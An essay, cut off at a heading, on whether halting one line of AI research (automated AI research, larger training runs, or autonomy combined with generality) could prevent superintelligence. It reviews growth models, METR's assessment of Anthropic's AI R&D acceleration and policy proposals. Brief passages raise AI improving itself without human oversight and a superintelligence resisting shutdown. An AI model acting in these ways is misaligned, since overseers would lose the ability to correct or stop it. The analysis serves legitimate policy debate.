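# Can Stopping One Line of AI Research Prevent General Superintelligence?

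## The claim and what it depends on

General superintelligence, or superintelligence for short, means an AI system that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies say they intend to build it. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to prevent them, and many of these people think governments can do so with a targeted halt, which means stopping the one line of research that leads to superintelligence while other AI research continues.

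As of early December 2026, superintelligence has not arrived, though it may be near. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, described it as still to come in a 30 November OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks it is close. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang believes models no longer lack intelligence, only "plumbing", experimentation and know-how in particular fields.

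### Narrow AI, general-purpose models and agents

Computers have outperformed people at single tasks for decades. The chess machine Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google's AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. *AI as IA* (2025) calls both "domain-specific" superintelligences, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because neither is useful outside its games. Systems that developers build and train for one kind of task are more plainly called narrow AI. A current example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also uses protein structure prediction as an example of narrow capability.

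A general-purpose model is a single trained model that can do many kinds of tasks. Large language models are the main type, and Astra is one of the newest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026.

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions by itself to reach a goal. Most current agents consist of a general-purpose model and software that lets it act. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions that OpenAI used AI to autonomously find, confirm and draft repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

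Autonomy is how far a system can pursue a goal over many steps without human direction, and it varies independently of breadth. A self-driving car is narrow but highly autonomous. A general chatbot has hardly any autonomy if it only answers one question and waits for the next. Campaigners who want AI's benefits without superintelligence often speak of tool AI, which is AI designed to answer questions, make predictions or carry out bounded tasks under human direction, with no goals of its own.

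Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces a five-level scale by the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who reject the two-way split into narrow and general. The highest level covers every human cognitive task in every domain. Anyone who wants to prohibit "general" systems has to pick a point on a scale like this.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) lies between today's models and superintelligence, and usually means AI at about human level in all areas. OpenAI's definition, as given in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which makes autonomy a requirement. Genewein and colleagues put superintelligence well above AGI and compare it with large organizations of people, whereas most campaigners compare it with individuals.

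### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Making one begins with pretraining. Developers take a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous body of text through it. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly so that the piece that really came next would have received a higher probability. Perplexity measures how well this has gone. For a text of N pieces, where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th piece before seeing it,

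perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure has gained some political interest because OpenAI now wants the industry to use it, alongside other evaluations, for common benchmarks of progress, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

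Developers don't program the resulting abilities into the model line by line. Andrea Miotti, founder and head of the campaign group ControlAI, stresses in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an article for the magazine Persuasion, that engineers grow the systems from data and that the inner workings are opaque even to them. This complicates a targeted halt, because developers choose the data, the size of the network and the training goal, but find out much of what the model can do only after training it.

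In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers shape the model more directly. They set it tasks with results they can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Reinforcement learning is part of post-training, which covers all the refinement after pretraining. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to review the evidence on general-purpose AI. One of its findings, highlighted in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, is that improvements increasingly come from post-training. The experts also found the results uneven, with models that handle complex material but fail to count objects.

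Developers then connect the model to tools and other software. A fairly simple program can give it a goal, let it search the web or run code, feed the results back, and repeat until the job is done. This turns a model that answers questions into an agent, and it doesn't require retraining.

All of this requires compute, the calculations done by specialised chips in large data centres. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and better methods raise it. Genewein and colleagues estimate three yearly growth factors, about 1.5 for the compute that a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which the researchers round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". They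 warn that each factor is uncertain. On the same figures, if spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year.

A halt could apply at several points in this process. A government could cap the compute used in a training run or forbid research into more efficient training methods. It could forbid certain training tasks, such as those that teach a model to do machine-learning research. It could restrict the software that lets a general-purpose model act unsupervised. Or it could let developers build a model freely but forbid them to use it in building its successor.

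### The claim as its advocates put it

The best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The Statement's more than 71,000 signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it.

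The preamble matters more to the idea of a targeted halt than the demand does, because it separates AI tools from superintelligence. It begins with the "unprecedented health and prosperity" that innovative AI tools may bring. It then says that companies building such tools also aim to build systems able to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's press release for the launch, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, states what the preamble only suggests, that the signatories want controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy and education and do not want to slow AI development. In the press release, the historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, reads the text more narrowly, as a requirement for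 adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Miotti puts the claim most directly. He wrote in September 2026 that a ban is "not about AI in general", which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he says that ControlAI's draft bill for the US Congress would prohibit superintelligence while ensuring that other AI development for defence and competitiveness continues. He wants states to make the prohibition worldwide through agreements backed by deterrence.

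His definition of superintelligence has changed, though. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, described it as AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks. The Persuasion article of June 2026 adds that such systems are fully autonomous and able to overpower countries' national security institutions. A system that answered every question better than any expert, but never acted unless asked, would probably count as superintelligence under the first definition but would not under the second. A legislator's choice between them would therefore determine whether a good deal of research is permitted.

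Des Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, comes closer to saying what the special ingredient might be. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he contrasts superintelligence with a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument and cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. But the Statement names an outcome, and a targeted halt needs a list of activities that laboratories can stop.

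### Four premises

Spelled out, the claim needs four things to be true:

1. Superintelligence needs an ingredient that other AI does not need.
2. Stopping the research on that ingredient is enough to prevent superintelligence.
3. The AI that remains still gives most of the benefits.
4. The stopped ability does not return by another route or through other people.

Each can be false while the rest are true, and the consequences differ.

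If superintelligence needs no special ingredient, a halt may still prevent it, but only by removing much of ordinary AI too. Del Schlangen raises this objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before the US Congress, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). He argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If he is right about the traits, the line between tools and superintelligence falls among products that people use now.

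There may also be several routes to superintelligence, each sufficient on its own, in which case stopping one is not enough. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, a shift to new methods, large collectives of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement, in which AI improves AI. These can run in parallel. If every government forbade AI systems to do AI research and every laboratory obeyed, the last pathway would close but the other three would stay open. Any of those three might still fall short of superintelligence. The researchers list frictions that could slow or stop each of them, and leave open how large those frictions are.

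The premise about benefits affects how much people would give up by stopping the research, not whether stopping it would prevent superintelligence. The falling cost of existing AI abilities supports this premise. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. People would benefit from these savings even if the most advanced AI stopped improving. However, part of the fall comes from more efficient algorithms, and some proposals would stop research on those as well. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker support. It argues that AI should specialise and give up striving for generality, but the goal it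 proposes is an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, which is hardly narrow AI.

The premise about return concerns whether the capability targeted by a ban can re-emerge from permitted work, while the premise about sufficiency concerns other routes to superintelligence that the ban leaves open. For example, a company that obeys a ban on training AI to do AI research may still train models to write ordinary software, and find that they have become good at AI research anyway. This is called capability convergence, the tendency of different research aims and methods to produce the same abilities, intended or not. It is one reason some drafters also want to restrict precursor capabilities, which they treat as a sign of superintelligence or a step towards it.

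The other way the research could return is through people the halt does not reach. Miotti accepts a version of this in the Persuasion article, where he warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could reduce the resources needed to build superintelligence so much that nobody could monitor them, and that terrorists might eventually manage to build it. He takes this as a reason to act quickly, but it also implies that a halt could hold for some years and then fail unless enforcement improved along with the technology.

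### Halting, pausing and slowing

A general pause stops all work on AI above some level of capability or compute, whatever its purpose, while a targeted halt stops one line of work and allows other work at that level. The two are easy to confuse. The title of Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes a targeted halt, but the summary below it describes a pause on the world's most advanced models. Senator Bernie Sanders asks for both, and the Act he sponsors includes them as separate measures, a temporary pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* explains.

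A third policy is to slow the frontier. Its chief advocate is Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants legislation that makes all frontier developers go more slowly and accept outside testing. OpenAI similarly wants to keep building smarter AI, with industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people that could move as safeguards improve. Miotti answers that slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction, since the destination stays the same.

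One item in Amodei's plan would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version. The rule falls between the categories because it singles out one line of research, as a targeted halt does, but only delays the work.

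### The three lines

Proposals for a targeted halt mostly aim at one of three lines of research.

The first is automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering behind better ones. The worry is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which each AI system builds a better one. A halt would apply to what developers do with a finished model, and perhaps to the tasks they train it on.

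The second is larger training runs, together with the algorithm research that can replace them. They are grouped because a developer who isn't allowed to use more compute can look for methods that get more out of the same amount.

The third is combining autonomy with generality. A halt here would stop developers from building highly capable systems that are both broad and able to act on their own, but would allow systems that are only one or the other. This is similar to a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute. The halt would mainly affect reinforcement learning for long tasks and the software that turns a model into an agent.

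## Stopping AI that does AI research

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Salvaggio (2026) traces today's talk of recursive self-improvement (RSI) to this argument, which he doubts, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The argument stayed hypothetical while AI did hardly any of the work of building AI.

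Early in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish. By August it did about a quarter, with people supervising, according to company figures cited by Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the drastic pace of AI progress since about the summer as the first of two reasons for slowing down. Automated AI research has since become the line of research that people most often propose to restrict, and even some opponents of a ban accept limits on it. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argues against outlawing the use of AI in AI research. But in *Iron Makes Iron*, a November essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he supports laws to stop AI from controlling the development of its successors without practical human oversight.

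Stopping AI from doing AI research also looks inexpensive for companies. Few customers buy AI to build more AI, so a company could in principle stop using its models that way and keep selling everything it sells now.

### How the loop works

Much of the work in an AI laboratory is trial and error. A researcher thinks of a change, perhaps to the training data or to the way the network learns, writes the code for it, tries it on a small model and reads the results. Changes that help go into the next large training run. AI speeds up this routine as follows:

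1. Researchers have an existing model write code, launch experiments and summarise the results.
2. The team tests more ideas each week and finds more improvements.
3. The next training run combines those improvements into a better model, which is usually better at coding and experiments too.
4. Researchers hand the new model a larger share of the work, and the next round takes less time.

Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that colleagues find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Rodriguez worries that as rounds of AI development get shorter, people have less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build the next one.

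People still run the process in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei uses the term "full" recursive self-improvement (RSI) only for a model that builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he calls this "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and that he thinks today's AI can't do it but may soon be able to.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the existing loop adds. Anthropic's best-known figure, as Salvaggio recounts it, is that Claude writes 80% of the code the company merges into its systems. But a laboratory can write a lot more code without learning much more. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate research output from code output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is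 as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

### A simple growth model

Let A be the level of a developer's software, measured by its algorithmic efficiency, and let R be research effort. Economists often describe research with a formula of this kind:

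growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles growth, but if it is 0.5, doubling the effort raises growth by only 41%, because people duplicate work or wait for one another. The exponent β measures how much harder the next improvement is once researchers have made the easy ones.

If only humans do research and their number stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). Each doubling therefore takes longer than the one before, but growth does not stop. If the laboratory keeps hiring, the extra people can offset the rising difficulty and keep growth steady. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes roughly this pattern in the years before AI helped much, with growth in staff and computing power making up for diminishing returns.

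If AI supplies the research effort, R rises in proportion to A and the formula becomes k × A^(λ−β). Each doubling is then faster than the last if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and λ−β is 0.3, the second takes about 4.9 months, and each later doubling also takes about 19% less time than the one before, because 2^(−0.3) = 0.81. If λ−β is −0.3, each doubling takes about 23% longer than the one before, so progress slows even though AI does all the research. The table compares both cases with fixed human effort, using illustrative rather than measured values, with β at 0.5 throughout.

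| Who supplies the effort | First four doublings, in months | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with λ = 0.8 | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2 | 21 months |
| AI, with λ = 0.2 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, 11.2 | 47 months |
| A fixed number of humans | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 | 67 months |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into 32 months. No real process can double infinitely many times in that period, so the formula must fail before then, though it doesn't show when.

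A halt on automated AI research moves a developer from one of the first two rows to the third. The developer then reaches the same 32-fold improvement after 67 months instead of 21, or somewhat later if it already relies on AI, because it would lose that help immediately. The halt could postpone superintelligence by years, which may be very valuable, but progress would continue at a slower pace. By itself, the halt does not prevent superintelligence unless human researchers would never have reached it without automation.

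The formula leaves out compute, which matters in two places. More training compute makes models better even if the software stands still, and researchers also need compute to run their experiments. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote for herself, adds both. She treats overall ability as software multiplied by training compute. If better software alone is to double the growth of the whole, software has to grow more than twice as fast as before, because the compute part hasn't sped up. She puts the factor at 2.5 to 3 and, to allow for uncertainty, works with 2 to 3. (With the yearly growth estimates of Genewein and colleagues, 3.75 for compute and 3 for algorithms, it comes to about 3.2.)

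She then assumes that researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she estimates that after some months labour would have to rise perhaps tenfold. If AI has doubled a laboratory's pace, then by this estimate its researchers are doing about ten days' work each day.

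If research is limited mainly by compute for experiments, extra AI labour achieves less. The feedback loop is then less likely to sustain itself, but a halt on automated research would also prevent less acceleration. In July 2026, METR published a note by two of its researchers, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, on the economics of a paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A single year's speed-up isn't enough to distinguish the table's first two rows, because both start with a large boost from AI and differ in what happens afterwards.

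### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a real laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Anthropic invited the study. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

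Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the team worked from 12 August to 29 October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that it examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing, employee surveys, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

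METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. It compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. Scores have since grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After weighing its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

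METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but, in METR's view, can't explain why it lasted. The timing fits AI better, since scores began to climb faster around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

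These figures allow a rough estimate of what a halt would do. If the pace is now 2 and used to be 1, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, a laboratory without AI help would fall back to about 1.2. By Cotra's reasoning it might fall further, because it has already found the easy improvements. But progress was fast at the old pace too, so a halt that restored it would still let AI change a great deal within two years. Rodriguez recalls that in late 2023 Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo, and that two years later Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging application.

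METR also found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Infobae reports that the team changed its view on this several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by acknowledging that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them rest on missing material. It adds that much of that material had several plausible readings. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*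 (2026) reproduces, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This creates a problem for anyone who wants to regulate this research, because the facts that would show a regulator how the loop works would also help competitors copy it.

According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI has automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In August, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than a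 factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the private data, and that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it has crossed the threshold. Crossing it does not oblige the company to stop, but Anthropic had planned to have better protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development in place by then.

### What else could explain the speed-up

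Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez calls this a fair point about the scores, but cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Shlegeris may well be right, but outsiders can't check his claim.

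METR's estimate also depends on which models are compared. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models, so Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models, including three that Anthropic finished training between July and October, rule this out. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on systems that outsiders can't examine.

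Another objection is that Anthropic's speed-up came from using more compute. Ball mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics, some of whom pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but Ball replies that laboratories also use compute to run their finished models, which write software, design experiments and generate training data, and that every frontier laboratory has increased this kind of compute enormously since METR's baseline period.

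The distinction matters less for a halt than one might expect, because running many copies of a model on research problems is automated AI research, whoever pays for the chips, and a ban would end it. The objection is stronger against the idea that the loop feeds itself. In the growth model, R would depend on ability multiplied by the number of copies at work. If most of the rise in R comes from buying more copies, the loop can go only as fast as spending, and a year of rapid growth is weak evidence of what better models would achieve without a larger budget.

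Salvaggio argues that rising scores on these tests may not carry over to the parts of research that can't be marked automatically, because a computer can mark the tests and laboratories train their models on tasks of the same kind. He describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents couldn't see the papers, and the researchers who wrote them graded the agents' work. The agents handled the engineering but failed at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when an approach had stopped working.

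That is good evidence that those agents could not have run a laboratory alone. It is weaker evidence against METR's finding, because at Anthropic people choose the hypotheses and AI does much of the rest. METR was told that AI mostly assists and that fully autonomous contributions are still rare, though it saw signs that they would soon matter more. Automatic grading could also hide progress. Rodriguez mentions that the growth in mathematics scores has hardly sped up, even while AI helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

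The public evidence supports the claim that AI is noticeably speeding up AI research at one company. It does not establish that the speed-up is a factor of two, and it is even weaker evidence that the process will compound. Informed people have nonetheless changed their forecasts considerably. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and Rodriguez writes that the report has led Greenblatt to consider superintelligence within one to two years much more likely. Dwarkesh Patel, whom Salvaggio cites, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within months but to match the best experts in every field only by 2030 or somewhat earlier. If Patel is right, automated research will still have years of work to do after it arrives, and a halt could interrupt it at any point in that time.

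### Ban it, delay it or leave it alone

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied to Amodei's second essay on 30 November, the evening it appeared. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, adding that he and Senator Sanders have a bill to do it. Common Dreams identifies the bill as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. Casar offered it as the alternative to Amodei's speed limit on RSI, but it would ban systems with certain traits, while Amodei would regulate how systems are developed. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules take effect, and the pause would restrict automated research more directly than the ban.

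In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI, calls for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiating an international slowdown. The pause is meant partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. If China refused, he would resume, as slowly as possible without falling behind. He believes a purely domestic measure can't be enough because making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

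Amodei proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker. People would use the time to study the new model. Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from running away while the reactor keeps producing power.

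Under Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, the company won't use any model that advances the frontier for research to make future models more capable, although it may use it for safety research. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters' observation that 14 days is far shorter than the period Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it would be extended if the company isn't satisfied by then.

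Amodei has other reasons to oppose a ban besides the fear that authoritarian states would build AI first. He thinks that the risk depends mainly on how carefully companies build AI, that the right choices would make it "very small", and that well-made AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He also argues that a company that leads the field can move its competitors towards safer practices, which it could hardly do if it stopped. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company's lead also pushes competitors to race towards superintelligence. Amodei's whole position depends on the belief that careful work can make AI safe, which Mowshowitz complains he asserts without argument.

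Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14 days are. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of RSI from AI of a decisive level. Six waits would total 84 days at 14 days each, and a substantial 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. Both totals assume that the laboratory stops work during each wait, but in practice it can keep working with the previous model. The wait then slows progress only a little when each round of improvement takes six months, but a great deal once a round takes two months. A 60 to 90 day rule would therefore slow a runaway loop most, which is when people would need it. Fourteen days would hardly matter except in a loop much faster than anything METR measured.

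Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the nonprofit CivAI, makes a related complaint in Common Dreams, that although Amodei firmly opposes full RSI, his rules would still let companies come dangerously close to it and would not prevent AI progress from speeding up dramatically. The same article reports doubts about Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI likes much of the essay but says that the only federal bill the company has supported did none of what Amodei describes. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, has the opposite worry, that the plan gives too much power to a regulator whom nobody has "aligned" and protects large companies that can afford the lawyers.

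Ball bases his case on a distinction between weak and strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this a normal part of the history of technology and one of its most powerful forces. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. He believes this has never happened, and he wants the law to prevent it by keeping humans in control of AI development.

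Ball reads METR's report as evidence of weak recursion only. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that mostly human researchers specify those tasks, following goals set by human managers. He admits that weak recursion could raise AI's abilities faster than ever over the next year or so, increasing the dangers in fields such as cryptography and biology. He proposes outside evaluators, disclosure of incidents, audits and strong security. He would not ban using AI to develop AI, because the same abilities could lead to new medicines and materials, and because every frontier company's safety plan relies on AI to monitor other AI and help with safety research. He fears that alarm about RSI will turn into hostility to any use of AI to improve AI, much as, in his view, parts of the climate movement went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth.

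His distinction is useful, but a legislator can't simply ban the strong kind and permit the weak. If METR is right, all of the measured acceleration happened with people in charge, so a law against strong recursion alone would not have slowed it. There is also no clear line between the two kinds. As the share of research that Claude does from start to finish rises from almost nothing to a quarter, and perhaps later to nine-tenths, Anthropic's staff may supervise all of it at every stage but understand less and less of it. Ball wants humans in control "not just in name but in actual fact", and a law requiring that would have to specify how an inspector could check it.

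### Whether this research can be separated from the rest

To do AI research, a model has to write and repair software, design and run experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. AI companies sell these same abilities to software firms and scientists. Programming exercises that prepare a model for AI research can't be distinguished from other programming exercises, and a model that can make a weather simulation run faster can probably do the same for a training run. A law that forbade developers to create these abilities would therefore take coding assistants off the market along with automated AI researchers. The first premise, that superintelligence needs an ingredient other AI doesn't, fails for the abilities involved in this line of research.

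A rule about how models are used has better prospects, and Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example. The company knows which of its teams try to make models more capable, and it can keep a new model from them while everyone else uses it, so customers lose nothing. The few firms that train frontier models are also easier to monitor than the millions of people who use those models.

Even so, permitted work can still make AI more capable. Anthropic exempts safety research, but Ball points out that two of its main branches, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and alignment (trying to give a model the intended goals), can also improve models' capabilities. A researcher on an exempt project could find a better training method by accident, or could use the exemption as cover to look for one. Engineering raises the same problem, since code that makes a data centre more efficient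 lowers prices for customers and also frees computing power for the next training run. If a company sells its best coding model to the public, other AI developers can use it for work that the company's own staff may not do, unless the rule also applies to them.

Drafters could try to avoid these difficulties by forbidding only research without human involvement. That rule would be too easy to satisfy, because a company could have an employee approve each result and continue as before. Forbidding any use of AI in AI research would be clearer, but it would outlaw researchers' coding assistants and much of the safety work that companies plan to do with AI. It would also ban what Ball describes as a longstanding practice in the field. The day after METR's report, Lorica listed what counts as AI-driven self-improvement among the questions that rules for frontier laboratories have to address. Amodei's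 wait avoids part of this question because it depends only on which model a team used and for what purpose. That works for a delay of a few months because researchers can still use the previous model for everything. A permanent halt would have to name an older model that researchers may always use, or return them to working without any.

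## Stopping larger training runs and the research that replaces them

A regulator can enforce a limit on training compute without deciding what counts as AI research, because it only has to check whether a training run exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. The rationale for such a limit is that general-purpose models have become more capable largely because developers trained them with more compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this relationship as reliable and adds that extra compute also lets researchers test more ideas. It cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods able to exploit more compute have led to breakthroughs more often than attempts to write human knowledge into AI by hand.

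Researchers express the relationship as a scaling law. Let L be the logarithm of perplexity, so that a lower L means better prediction of text, and let C be training compute. Then

L = E + a × C^(−b)

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit a and b to experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured b at about 0.093 for small language models, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the error above E. Developers can forecast L this way, but not the abilities that come with it.

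Compute also depends on physical chips. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute points out that anyone can copy software across a border at almost no cost, while AI chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. One firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. A government that knows how many chips a company has and how long they ran can work out the largest model the company could have trained.

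### Two proposed caps

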